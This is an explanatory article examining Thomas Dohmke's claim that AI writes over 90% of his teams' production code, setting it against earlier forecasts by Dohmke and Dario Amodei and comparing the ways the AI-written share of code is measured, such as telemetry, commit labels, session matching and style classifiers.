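# Thomas Dohmke's statement that AI writes over 90% of his teams' code

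## What Dohmke said, and from what position

Thomas Dohmke is a software developer who became chief executive of GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing program code, in November 2021. He now runs Entire, a start-up that makes tools for working with AI-written code. In November 2026 he gave an interview to the Open Data Science Conference (ODSC), which runs events and training for people who work with data and AI. He said, in substance, that people on his teams type almost none of their production code (the code that runs in a product people use) because AI writes it. He also said that the 90% mark, once forecast to be years away, has already been passed.

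The first claim describes a workplace, while the second compares the present with a forecast. They also differ in strength. Suppose a team adds 10,000 lines of code in a month. If AI wrote 90% of them, people typed 1,000 lines. If AI wrote 99%, people typed 100. "Almost none" sounds much more like the second case, so a team could be well past 90% and still fall short of what Dohmke describes.

The claim about the 90% mark could also refer to either Dohmke's own teams or the whole software industry. If he meant his teams, the claim follows from what he said about typing and adds only that the change came sooner than expected. If he meant the industry, the claim is far bigger, and evidence from one company could not establish it. The narrower reading is safer because he can vouch for his own teams.

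"His teams" presumably means the engineers at Entire, but the summarised statement doesn't specify how many there are, what period the figure covers or, most importantly, how it was measured. Someone may have counted lines, or Dohmke may have been giving his impression. A manager who hasn't seen a colleague write a function by hand since the spring is unlikely to be badly wrong about who writes the functions. But nobody can tell 88% from 96% by impression, and people tend to forget the small repairs they typed themselves, such as renaming a variable or correcting a number.

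In an interview of this kind, a founder can also give a round number without being asked how it was calculated. Sheamus McGovern founded ODSC, according to Super Data Science's *Future-Proofing Your Career in the AI Era*, and the organisation talks mainly to practitioners. ODSC describes its podcast as a mixture of expert interviews, career talks and profiles of AI start-up founders.

### How code gets into a product

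A program is text, stored in anything from one file to many thousands. Programmers keep the files in a repository, a folder that also stores the history of every change. GitHub hosts repositories and gives people a place to discuss what should go into them. It has 180 million users, according to Hiner in *GitHub’s path to a billion developers*.

When an online shop charges some customers the wrong delivery fee, a developer finds the code that calculates the fee, changes a few lines and runs the tests, small programs that check whether everything still works. The developer saves the change as a commit, a labelled step in the program's history, and opens a pull request, which proposes the change for others to review. In code review, a colleague reads the changed lines, asks why one of them is there and perhaps requests another test. Once the colleague is satisfied, the developer merges the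 change into the main version of the program. The new lines become production code when the shop puts that version on its servers, but any attempts the developer discarded do not.

The word "production" matters in Dohmke's statement because AI is very good at writing prototypes and throwaway scripts, and a company that counted those could reach a high percentage without trusting AI with anything important. Customers use production code, and someone has to approve it and fix its errors.

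AI can help with the change to the shop in two quite different ways. The older is code completion, where the developer opens the file and starts typing, and the tool suggests the next lines. The developer accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or ignores it and keeps typing. The developer still decides where in the program to work and sees each line as it is added.

With a coding agent, the developer doesn't need to open the file. The developer writes an instruction in plain language, such as "Customers with two saved addresses pay the fee for the wrong one. Find out why, fix it and add a test." The agent searches the repository, reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again as many times as needed. It can then open its own pull request. In a 2025 interview with Dohmke for Forward Future, Matthew Berman compared using agents to taking a hand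 almost off the steering wheel.

The difference limits what "almost none" can mean. With completion, however good the suggestions get, a person has to start the line, move to the next place and fill in whatever the tool missed, so some typed code nearly always remains. With an agent, a developer can make every important decision about what to build and still type no code that day. Dohmke's description is therefore hard to believe of a team that works by completion but quite ordinary for one that hands its tasks to agents.

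It also explains why an older figure of his differs from the new one. In the same interview with Forward Future, when Dohmke still ran GitHub, he said that Copilot, GitHub's AI coding tool, was writing 25% of the code. That figure is about a product, while the 90% is about his own teams, and in between, the tool that people mean by "AI" changed from completion to agents. Plotting the two on one graph would therefore misleadingly suggest a steep climb. Both are AI-written shares, meaning the percentage of a body of code that an AI produced, and such a share is hard to interpret without knowing which body of code it refers to.

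Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports that code from coding agents grew 1,400% in 2026. That growth makes a high share of AI-written code on some teams more plausible. It doesn't show what the share is, because a quantity that starts small can grow that fast and still be a minor part of the total.

In the shop example, typing the lines was only one step. GitHub's own guide to working with agents, *Beyond code generation* (Liffen and Holleran, 2026), starts from the observation that writing code got faster while the work around it didn't. It covers planning, review and the investigation of faults in running products as well as writing code. Even if Dohmke's claim about typing is entirely true, it leaves open who does the rest of the work and how long it takes them.

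### From GitHub to Entire

Dohmke has spent most of his career making tools for other programmers. He holds a doctorate in mechanical engineering from the University of Glasgow and co-founded HockeyApp, a service that let app developers test unfinished versions and collect crash reports. He led it until Microsoft acquired it in 2014, according to PyData's *Thomas Dohmke* (2022), a speaker's biography for a programming conference. Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018, and Dohmke took charge of it in 2021.

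AI became part of everyday programming during his years there. WeAreDevelopers' *Thomas Dohmke*, another speaker profile, credits him with overseeing the launch of Copilot and describes him as expecting agents to reinforce human developers. He committed to the general idea early, giving a 2022 keynote at the PyData conference titled "AI is the future of software development".

Dohmke was enthusiastic about AI but acknowledged its limits. He told Forward Future that he doubted the GPT model of the time would work when he first saw it, and changed his mind when it did. In Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*, he said the human brain was still far more advanced than the models behind current AI.

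In August 2025, Dohmke announced that he would leave GitHub. His new company, Entire, launched publicly in February 2026 with a $60 million seed round, the first large investment a start-up takes from outsiders. The investors valued it at $300 million. In *GitHub's Ex-CEO Bets On a Future in Which Humans No Longer Look*, Holmes writes that Entire grew partly out of Dohmke's view that most developers may soon stop looking at the code AI writes.

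That opinion is also Dohmke's business plan. On October 26, 2026, shortly before the ODSC interview, Entire launched a platform for hosting and reviewing code, which it pitches as an alternative to GitHub, the company Dohmke used to run. Kelly (2026), in *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke’s startup just unveiled a GitHub alternative*, describes it as offering GitHub's staple features with agents added. According to Bishop (2026), in *Former GitHub CEO launches rival platform built for AI coding agents*, it replaces the pull request with a feature in which AI agents score each change, so that developers can merge without reading every line.

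### Dohmke as a witness

Dohmke is in an excellent position to know how much of his own teams' code AI writes. He runs the company, Entire, and would have every chance to notice if its engineers were routinely writing functions by hand. People outside the field sometimes say "AI writes the code" about a tool that only completes what a developer has started typing, but Dohmke was in charge of GitHub when Copilot launched and is unlikely to make that mistake. He sees far fewer developers at Entire than he did at GitHub, but he can observe their work more closely, which makes it easier to tell how much of the code they write themselves.

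Even so, his estimate could be wrong. A person can watch a team every day and still be off by 10 percentage points, which is the difference between 90% and all of the code. Expertise doesn't help much with this, because he can recognise an agent's work but would still have to add up how much of the code it wrote.

Dohmke also has a financial interest in the claim. Entire's platform is worth most to customers whose agents produce more code than people can read. A company whose engineers still typed most of their code and reviewed one another's pull requests as usual would have less reason to leave GitHub for it. Dohmke therefore benefits when potential customers conclude that the change has already happened and that they are late. He also benefits when investors believe this, and they put in their $60 million before the platform launched. If his figure is wrong, it is more likely to be too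 high than too low.

Dohmke's commercial interest is a reason to discount what he says, but it also affects how his teams work. A company that builds tools for agents has good reasons to use agents for nearly everything, if only to find its product's faults before customers do. Its engineers presumably knew this when they joined. The same interest is therefore a reason to expect that his claim about typing is roughly true at Entire, though it also makes his teams a poor guide to other people's.

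Entire is also a young company, so hardly any of its code can be much more than a year old. A bank or an airline may depend on decades-old programs full of unwritten rules that only come to light when a change breaks one. An agent has to work out those rules from the code, and a mistake can stop payments or ground passengers. At Entire, most of the people who chose the code's structure are still around to ask, and they could arrange it from the start so that agents could navigate it. A small company also needs fewer approvals before a merge.

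Because Entire is new, practically all the code in its repositories dates from a time when capable agents were available. The AI-written share of this month's code should therefore be close to the share for the whole product. At a company with twenty years of hand-typed code, the two shares can be very different.

Entire being an unusual company does not make Dohmke's statement false, because the statement, read narrowly, is only about Entire. A count of the code in all the changes Entire merged over some stated months could settle whether it is true, given a rule for lines that a person corrected by hand after an agent wrote them. Without such a count, his account is decent evidence that a small, new and willing team can work with almost no typing. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI writes over 90% of the code anywhere else.

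## Forecasts of the 90% mark and what happened

Whether the 90% mark came early depends on who expected it, and when. Dohmke has made forecasts about AI and programming since 2022, but of different quantities, first Copilot's share of the code in certain files and later a score on a test. The forecast closest to his ODSC statement came from other developers GitHub interviewed for an essay he published in August 2025.

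### Copilot's share of the code

GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. The team soon reported that the tool was writing 25% of the code in Python files where developers had switched it on. Dohmke told Sequoia Capital that people at GitHub couldn't believe the number at first and sent the team back to check its usage data. The 25% he mentioned to Forward Future in 2025 is probably this early figure, because GitHub had published much higher ones by then.

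A year after the preview, GitHub (2022) put the share at nearly 40% in popular languages such as Python. In February 2023, a post under Dohmke's name (GitHub, 2023) gave 27% for the same month, June 2022, which was about 13 points lower. The 27% was probably an average over all languages, which would explain why it was lower. The post's new figure was 46%, or 61% among developers using Java.

Dohmke built his first forecast on the higher of the two. By his own later account, he said in a keynote in June 2022 that Copilot was writing 40% of the code and would write 80% in five years, "in those files where it's enabled". The forecast was therefore for June 2027. News coverage tended to omit the condition about files. The Decoder, an AI news site, used the heading "Copilot to generate 80 percent of code in five years", and NBC Connecticut's *Microsoft's GitHub Copilot AI Is Making Rapid Progress*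 also left the condition out of its opening summary.

Counting only files where Copilot is on can give it a much higher share than counting all code. Suppose a developer writes ten files of equal length in a month and has Copilot on in three of them. If Copilot writes 40% of those three files, it has written 12% of the month's code. The 40% figure also excludes developers who never installed Copilot.

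The share of code is also easy to confuse with the share of suggestions that developers accept. ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* reported in 2022 that developers accepted 26% of Copilot's suggestions. That rate is compatible with Copilot writing 40% of the code. For example, if Copilot makes 100 suggestions of three lines each and the developer accepts 26, Copilot contributes 78 lines. If the developer types another 117, Copilot's share is 40%.

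Dohmke explained the measurement in an interview from about mid-2023, Freethink's *GitHub CEO says Copilot will write 80% of code "sooner than later"*. GitHub tracked how often people pressed the tab key, which accepts a suggestion, and how much of the code in those files came from Copilot. He also repeated the 80% forecast, but changed the timing from five years to "sooner than later". The change is understandable, because the average had risen 19 points in the eight months to February 2023 and at that pace would have passed 80% in the spring of 2024. Nobody can score the new forecast, though, because it doesn't give a date.

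In the same interview he said that developers would still have to review all the code, at least for the foreseeable future. Now, about three years later, his company sells a platform that lets developers merge changes without reading every line.

### A test score that became a share of tasks

Dohmke first predicted a year for a 90% figure in about June 2024, in the quick-fire round at the end of his interview with Sequoia Capital. A host asked when "the 50 percent threshold for SWE-agent" would be reached, and he answered 2025. He said 2028 for 90%, then a moment later called that answer too pessimistic.

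SWE-agent is a program that uses a language model to attempt SWE-bench, a standard test of programming ability. Each problem consists of a real open-source program and a real bug report. The model has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests, so a score of 50% means it fixed half the bugs. Dohmke was almost certainly predicting scores on SWE-bench, which the host had mentioned in the introduction.

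Dohmke gave one-word answers about a test, but Sequoia's written summary of the interview presents them as a forecast about software engineering as a whole. According to the summary, he expects agents to be capable of half of the tasks in software engineering by 2025 and 90% by 2028.

The forecast of 2028 was too pessimistic about SWE-bench. Models went from low single digits to nearly 100% on the test within two years, according to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic.

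The summary's version is harder to score, and a 90% share of code doesn't show whether it came true, because the share of code AI writes and the share of tasks it completes can vary independently. If a team finishes ten tasks, nine might be 20-line fixes that agents complete alone, and the tenth a 2,000-line feature that a developer writes by hand. AI would then have done 90% of the tasks but written about 8% of the code. Agents could also write nearly every line of all ten changes while a developer finds the cause of each fault, sets up the test environment and agrees on the behaviour with a customer. In that case, AI would have written over 90% of the code without finishing any of the tasks by itself.

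Dohmke told Freethink that developers spend two to four hours a day writing code and the rest on things such as meetings and crash reports. An agent that did all of the typing would therefore take over at most half of an eight-hour day. If the 2028 forecast is about tasks, Dohmke's statement to ODSC about typing can't show that the forecast has come true.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, draws the same distinction. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a series of stages. In the first, which Dohmke says his teams have passed, AI writes 90% of the lines of code. Amodei called this "a very weak criterion". AI then writes all of the lines. Next, it does 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, and then all of the tasks engineers do today. He expects demand for engineers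 to fall by 90% only after that.

### What 22 heavy users expected

Dohmke discussed the share of code written by AI again in his essay "Developers, Reinvented", which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog on August 9, 2025, the month Dohmke announced he was leaving GitHub. The essay drew on interviews with 22 developers who already used AI tools heavily. About half of them expected AI to write 90% of their code within two years, and the other half thought it likely within five, which puts the deadlines at August 2027 and August 2030.

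Of the forecasts connected with Dohmke, this one best fits his remark to ODSC, because it concerns 90% of code and its dates were years away. He spoke in November 2026, only 15 months after the forecast. If he described his teams accurately, they reached 90% sooner than even the more optimistic half of the 22 had expected to reach it themselves.

The comparison is reasonable between similar groups, but it can't be extended to developers in general. The 22 were enthusiasts talking about their own code, and the engineers at Entire are presumably enthusiasts too. Conffab's *Developers, Reinvented*, a commentary on the essay, points out that the sample was very small and drawn from the people keenest on these tools, and that the author ran a company with a large stake in their use. Half of the sample is 11 people, so two or three different participants could have changed the result.

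In the passage that Willison picked out, the developers rarely named time saved as the main benefit of working with agents. They talked more about attempting ambitious work. If they were right, the AI-written share is rising partly because AI writes code that nobody would otherwise have written, which turned out to matter for judging the best-known forecast of the 90% mark.

### Amodei's three to six months

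Amodei made that forecast, and it was far bolder than anything Dohmke had said. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), a public conversation held on March 10, he was answering a question about jobs. He thought the world would be "there in three to six months", with AI writing 90% of the code, so the window closed on September 10, 2025. He was more cautious in saying that AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months. He said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure, though he expected AI to take over those jobs eventually.

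Whether the forecast came true depends almost entirely on whose code he meant, and he didn't say. He introduced it with "what we are finding", which suggests that he was thinking of Anthropic, but someone who hears "the code" will naturally think of everybody's. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as AI writing 90% of "all the code produced".

The forecast failed if it is read as covering all software. The Information, a technology news site, said so in September 2025, as the forecast period was ending. Its reporters asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, which gave the prediction an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence. Rahul Sonwalkar, founder of the start-up Julius AI, told the reporters he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote 90% of the code for the visible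 parts of websites and apps, at least as a first draft, but he thought the share was significantly lower for the systems behind them. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* likewise found that companies were using more AI-written code but that the predicted industry-wide change hadn't happened.

Amodei's forecast fell short even at Anthropic, where it was most likely to hold. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly.

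*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, quotes these exchanges and gives the most careful scoring of the forecast. Redwood drew on Amodei's public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that AI wrote roughly 50% of merged code across the company and about 90% on a minority of teams. With single-use scripts included, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Redwood judged that the forecast hadn't come true, because people usually mean merged code when they talk about how much code an engineer writes.

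These are one outsider's estimates, since Anthropic hadn't published a count, but Redwood was explicit about what it was estimating and Amodei wasn't. The episode is also a reason to be cautious about Dohmke's statement. Amodei could have found out the true figure, yet if Redwood is right, his was some 40 points too high before Benioff's question led him to qualify it. That's a much larger error than one would expect from a manager's impression. Dohmke would have less excuse for such an error, though, because Entire is far smaller than Anthropic.

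Redwood expected Anthropic to reach the 90% mark 9 to 15 months after the forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026, rather than in three to six months. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, by Anthropic's own count. "More than 80%" could include 90%, but a company that had reached 90% would normally say so.

By early 2026, the forecast looked more accurate for the leading AI companies as a group. Amodei told Patel that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that some engineers at the leading labs put the figure for their own work at 100%, though it noted that the situation was different elsewhere. Those figures are for individual engineers, not company averages, and they came months after the September date in the forecast. Still, Amodei was much closer for this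 group than for the industry, and being several months late is a fairly small error for a change of this size.

Twelve months after the forecast, some sceptics had come round to it, even when it was read as covering all software. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had saved the prediction in March 2025 expecting to laugh at it. His post *Claim Chowder* (2026) said that 90% of the lines written that day may well have come from AI. He had no count to support this, but he noted that AI-written lines need not replace lines that people would have typed. If developers type 1,000 lines, as they did a year earlier, and AI adds 9,000 lines for apps that nobody would otherwise have built, AI has written 90% of the code without replacing any typing.

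Whether those extra lines should count is a matter of taste. Redwood counts them if they are the kind a human engineer might have written. On the forum LessWrong, a review of predictions for 2025 marked Amodei's forecast "False in the relevant sense" and rejected line counts as a measure because a short script can generate any number of lines. A commenter objected that lines are a fairly natural way to measure code and that this is probably what Amodei meant.

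The table sets the forecasts side by side, using the host's question rather than Sequoia's summary for the 2024 entry.

| Forecaster | Date | Quantity | Population | Due | Outcome as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dohmke | June 2022 | Copilot writes 80% of code | Files with Copilot switched on | June 2027 | Not yet due; 46% in February 2023 |
| Dohmke | About mid-2023 | Copilot writes 80% of code | Probably the same files | "Sooner than later" | No date to score |
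| Dohmke | About June 2024 | Test scores of 50%, then 90% | Bug reports in SWE-bench | 2025 and 2028 | Scores near 100% by June 2026 |
| 22 developers interviewed by GitHub | August 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Their own code | August 2027 (half of them), August 2030 (the rest) | Not yet due; Dohmke says his own teams have passed 90% |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Not stated | June to September 2025 | Missed for all software; about 50% at Anthropic in October 2025, though some teams reached 90% |
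| Amodei | March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | Not stated | March 2026 | Some engineers at leading labs reported 100%; Anthropic as a whole reported more than 80% in May 2026 |

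## How the share of AI-written code is counted

Redwood Research's two estimates for Anthropic, about 50% of merged code and closer to 90% with single-use scripts included, can both be right because they apply the same formula to different bodies of code:

AI-written share = AI-written units ÷ (AI-written units + human-written units) × 100

The share of AI-written code can be measured in characters, lines or whole changes. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, uses lines. Its "AI contribution rate" is the number of AI-generated lines that developers committed, divided by all the lines they committed, whether written by AI or people. The result also depends on at what point the lines are counted, and on who gets the credit when a person changes a line that an agent wrote. Those two choices can move the result by more than 20 percentage points for the same code.

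### One month of code

Suppose a team's agents generate 50,000 lines in a month, and the team merges 20,000 of them. The developers type another 1,000 lines and merge all of them, and they edit 2,000 of the agents' merged lines. The team merges 100 changes, and 70 of them contain no line that a person typed.

| What the team counts | AI-written | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated lines | 50,000 | 51,000 | 98.0% |
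| Merged lines, by who first wrote them | 20,000 | 21,000 | 95.2% |
| Merged lines, with edited lines as human | 18,000 | 21,000 | 85.7% |
| The same, without 8,000 unedited agent-written lines of tests and boilerplate | 10,000 | 13,000 | 76.9% |
| Merged changes without a typed line | 70 | 100 | 70% |

The 98.0% is the least informative of these, because it includes 30,000 generated lines that the team never used. An agent may write a function, see it fail a test and write it again, and every attempt adds to its total. According to Git AI, a tool that records which lines agents wrote, agents generate an average of 20 lines for each one that reaches production. At that rate, the 20,000 useful lines in this example would take 400,000 generated ones, and the share would rise to 99.8%.

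Merged lines are a better basis for a claim about production code, but some are later deleted. The team could wait six weeks and count the lines that remain. If it had deleted 5,000 of the agents' lines by then and none of the typed ones, the agents' share would have fallen only from 95.2% to 93.8%, even though a quarter of their merged lines were gone. When agents write nearly all the code, their share is a poor measure of how much of their work was worth keeping.

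The 2,000 edited lines account for the drop from 95.2% to 85.7%. In one of them, a developer may have renamed a variable, and in another, reversed the condition that decides which customers pay. Counting both lines as human-written overstates the developer's part in the first, while counting both as the agent's omits the developer's change to how the second works.

Counting smaller units reduces the problem. Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written* explains that Windsurf, the company's code editor, counts bytes (roughly, characters) and credits the developer with those they changed by hand. If all lines in the example were equally long and each edit changed a tenth of a line, the AI-written share would be 94.3% of characters.

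Boilerplate is repetitive code that a program needs but that takes little thought to write. Cognition notes that there can be 10 or 100 times as much of it as core logic, and that the few lines developers still type are more likely to be core logic. That's a reason to also calculate the share without boilerplate, but boilerplate is still production code. A strict count of production code would leave out tests, which normally don't run in the product, and throwaway scripts, although a developer would otherwise have had to write them.

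Counting by change gives the lowest figure here because a change doesn't count as AI-written if a person typed even one line of it. Anthropic's dashboard for customers of Claude Code, its coding agent, uses the opposite rule: it counts a merged pull request as AI-assisted if the agent wrote at least one line. If people had written only two of the team's 100 changes entirely by hand, that rule would give 98% instead of 70%.

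### Completion telemetry

GitHub's early figures for Copilot came from telemetry, which is usage data that a tool collects automatically. Google uses a similar method for its internal editor, and *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. The editor logs the characters that developers type, paste and accept from AI suggestions. Google divides the accepted characters by the sum of all three, ignoring pasted files and any other paste of 1,000 characters or more.

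Over four weeks in March 2025, the formula gave 28.7%, or 70.6% with pasted text left out of the denominator. These figures imply that about 29 of every 100 characters came from AI suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. Some of the pasted text was presumably old code moved from one file to another, and some may have come from a chatbot in another window. The formula treats both kinds of pasted text the same, so either percentage would match the true AI-written share only by luck.

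Telemetry also records code when a developer accepts a suggestion, which may be long before the code is finished. Swarmia's *GitHub Copilot activity breakdown*, a help page from a company that analyses software teams' work, notes that an engineer could accept 200 lines while producing a 10-line pull request. It warns customers against using such data to calculate the share of code written by AI.

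The method works even less well for agents. GitHub explained in *Copilot usage metrics dashboard and API in public preview* that an agent edits files directly, retries and corrects itself, so the developer has no suggestion to accept. Adding up all of the agent's edits would count its failed attempts too.

The data also has gaps. According to GitHub's *Reconciling Copilot usage metrics across dashboards, APIs, and reports*, the line counts omit developers who turn off telemetry in their editors, though the total of active users may still include them. Until mid-2026, the reports also showed zero suggested lines for everyone using Copilot from the command line, a text window for typing instructions to the computer. GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026) announced a fix for this in July, and another for edits that the system could count twice.

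Cognition's Windsurf avoids some of these problems by waiting until a developer commits. It then compares the AI-written bytes that are still there with those the developer typed, and leaves large pastes out of both totals. But until June 2025 it counted only completions as AI-written, not the agent's edits, and most customers had shares of 30% to 50%. When the agent's edits were added on June 12, the shares rose sharply overnight, and Cognition now tells customers to expect 85% or more. A manager who saw only the graph could easily have concluded that the team had changed how it worked that week.

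### Labels on commits

Many agents label their commits, either by committing from their own account or by adding a line to the commit message that names the tool as co-author. Dividing the number of labelled commits in a repository's history by the total number of commits gives the AI share. *How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code* describes a company that got the 65% figure this way for a group of developers trying out Claude.

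The method is popular with researchers because outsiders can use it on any public repository without access to the developers' computers. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of the quality of AI-written code, used labels to find 6,699 repositories with AI-written commits. It could find only the commits where the AI tool had left an explicit trace.

AI-written code often carries no trace of its origin. Claude Code users can replace its label with any text, and users of Cursor, another AI code editor, can turn its label off. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, studied 7.8 million commits but had to exclude OpenAI's Codex because they couldn't identify its work with their rules. They advise researchers to treat the number of labelled commits as a lower bound on what agents did.

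They also describe a dispute that searching for labels could not settle. A contributor to an open-source media player proposed a change that added 8,770 lines across 95 files. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said AI had only helped with autocompletion. None of the commits had a label, so a count based on labels would have recorded them all as human-written.

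Counting labels can also overstate AI use. In April 2026, Microsoft's VS Code editor began naming Copilot as co-author by default, and a bug added the label even when the developer hadn't used Copilot. The Linux news site It's FOSS reported that Microsoft later turned the setting off by default. Counts that cover those weeks will include some false labels.

Even a correct label is crude, because it applies to the whole commit. An agent that wrote five lines out of 500 leaves the same label as one that wrote all 500. Developers also often squash a pull request, combining its commits into one, so a single label can cover several people's work.

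### Recorded sessions matched to lines

A company that has its agents' session records can look for their output in the merged code. Anthropic does this for Claude Code customers who connect their GitHub repositories. When a developer merges a pull request, the system extracts the added lines and finds the sessions that edited the same files from 21 days before the merge to two days after. It compares these lines with the sessions' output, ignoring differences in spacing, quotation marks and capitalization. It does not count a line as Claude Code's if a developer has rewritten more than 20% of it.

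The system skips files that other programs generate and ignores lines that are blank or contain only a bracket. Anthropic describes the results as deliberate underestimates. For instance, a session from four weeks before the merge doesn't count, even if the agent wrote every line of the change.

Matching can miss AI-written lines, so a line without a match wasn't necessarily typed by a person. Cursor's *Usage Analytics* describes a similar system, which stores a signature of each AI-written line on the developer's computer and looks for it in that developer's later commits. If a formatting program changes the line before the commit, the signature may no longer match. Cursor counts every unmatched line as "Other", a category that also includes typed lines and presumably code written by rival companies' agents.

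Subtracting Anthropic's figure of more than 80% for May 2026 from 100 doesn't show how much code its engineers still type. Anthropic says that its matching has gaps, and that the lines not attributed to Claude include automatically generated code that nobody typed. If Claude wrote 80 of every 100 merged lines, another program generated 10 and people typed 10, Claude's share would be 80% of all the lines but 89% of those written by either Claude or a person.

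The calculation can also change. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Dashboard AI Share of Committed Code metrics changed*, a user asked whether the company had altered its rules and was told that it had refined them over time, so the same period might now show a different share. Two screenshots taken in different months are therefore weak evidence of a trend.

A tool can record who wrote each line as it appears, which makes later matching unnecessary. This provenance record shows who or what wrote a piece of code and from which instructions. Git AI, now part of OpenAI, saves a checkpoint after every edit by an agent it supports and marks the new lines as AI-written. If a developer changes the file before the agent's next turn, Git AI marks the changed lines as human-written. When the developer commits, it attaches the list of lines and sessions to the commit. It updates the list when developers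 rearrange the history, but the tracking still fails after some operations, such as moving a file with Git's own command.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard for such records, classifies code as human, AI, mixed or unknown. In the invented month, the team could record 18,000 merged lines as AI, 2,000 as mixed and 1,000 as human, and readers could decide how to count the mixed lines. The draft doesn't settle how tools should preserve the records when developers combine or rearrange commits.

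A complete set of provenance records would be the best test of Dohmke's statement. Entire should be able to produce one, since its product records agents' sessions.

### Classifiers that guess from style

Where nobody recorded which code AI wrote, researchers can train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, to tell AI-written code from human-written code. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) explains how to build one for Python. The researchers took functions that people had written, had one language model describe each in English, and had another write a new function from the description. This gave them pairs of functions that did nearly the same job, one written by a person and one by AI, which they used to train the classifier.

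The classifier scored 0.964 on functions it hadn't seen. Given a random AI-written function and a random human-written one, it would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI's about 96% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The test was fairly easy, however, because each function was written entirely by AI or entirely by a human. Real commits often contain lines written by agents, lines typed by people and lines that both worked on.

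Horikawa and colleagues tested classifiers on real commits after removing the agents' labels. The best score was 0.859, and most of the clues were in the commit messages and the size of the changes. A typical message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. When the classifiers had only the changed code, the score fell to 0.716. One classifier scored 0.543, little better than guessing, when it had to tell Claude Code's commits from human commits of similar size.

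A classifier with a respectable score can still produce a bad estimate when agents' commits are rare. In this test, 5.9% of the commits came from labelled agents, or 590 in every 10,000. At its chosen threshold, the best classifier would flag about 880 commits in every 10,000, of which only about 290 would be from labelled agents. A researcher who simply counted the flags would report a share of 8.8%, about one and a half times the labelled share. Some of the apparent false alarms may be unlabelled agents' work, but the classifier can't be used to confirm this because it was trained on the same labels.

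Detecting AI-written code by its style is even less reliable with new tools. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, a classifier based on vocabulary scored 0.524 on its commits. People's commit messages have also become longer since agents arrived, which weakens the most useful clue. Style can help a reviewer decide which commits to look at first, but it's a poor way to check whether a particular team has passed 90%.

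### Engineers' own estimates

The easiest method is to ask the engineers. They can recall using code from a chatbot or a second company's agent, which one vendor's dashboard would miss. But two engineers with identical months may give different answers if one includes discarded code and the other counts only merged lines. In the invented month, an engineer could honestly answer either 98% or 86%.

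Surveys often ask for a range instead of a number. LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (2026), for example, reports how many teams use AI for 25% of their code or less. A range is easier to estimate from memory, but one such as "over 75%" would not distinguish a team at 80% from one at 99%.

People may also generalise from the colleagues they know best. Redwood Research mentions an Anthropic employee who told a conference in 2025 that AI wrote 90% of the company's code. Redwood considers this false, but the employee may have worked on one of the teams where it was true.

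### What "typed by a person" measures

Dohmke spoke of production code, which suggests counting merged lines. In the invented month, people typed 1,000 of the 21,000 merged lines, or 4.8%, which most listeners would accept as "almost none". But editing also involves typing, and including edited lines raises the human share to 3,000 lines, or 14.3%, which is hard to call "almost none". The team is therefore above the 90% mark if edited lines are credited to the agents, and below it if they are credited to people.

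Developers can also type little of their code without AI writing most of it. In the data from Tabachnyk and colleagues, Google's developers typed about 12% of the characters in March 2025, AI suggestions supplied 29%, and pasting supplied the rest. Pasting probably accounts for much less of the code on a team that works through agents, so Dohmke's two statements are more likely to be consistent.

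Counting keystrokes also doesn't show how closely a developer directed the agent. One developer might spend a morning writing instructions that specify which database to use and what should happen if a payment fails twice, then reject the agent's first two attempts and merge the third. Another might write "fix the failing test" and merge the result without reading it. In both cases the AI-written share is 100%, because instructions and rejected attempts aren't part of the merged code.

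Willison (2025) quoted an engineer who said AI wrote 90% of their code but who still had to correct the code's design. The engineer had asked an agent for a rate limiter, which stops a service from accepting too many requests at once. The agent's version worked, but it stored its data badly and lacked jitter, the small random delays that keep rejected users from all trying again at the same moment. The engineer thought someone who understands rate limiters could fix these flaws easily, but that they were dangerous for anyone who doesn't. If an agent made the repair on the engineer's instructions, the finished rate limiter would count as entirely AI-written.

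## What other companies report

Armin Ronacher, the engineer with the flawed rate limiter, created Flask, a popular toolkit for building websites in Python. He doesn't sell a coding model. In September 2025 he wrote that an infrastructure component he had started at his new company was "probably north of 90% AI-written code". Willison (2025), in *Armin Ronacher*, remarked that the 90% figure had until then come mostly from people selling AI tools, and that he was now hearing it from much more credible sources.

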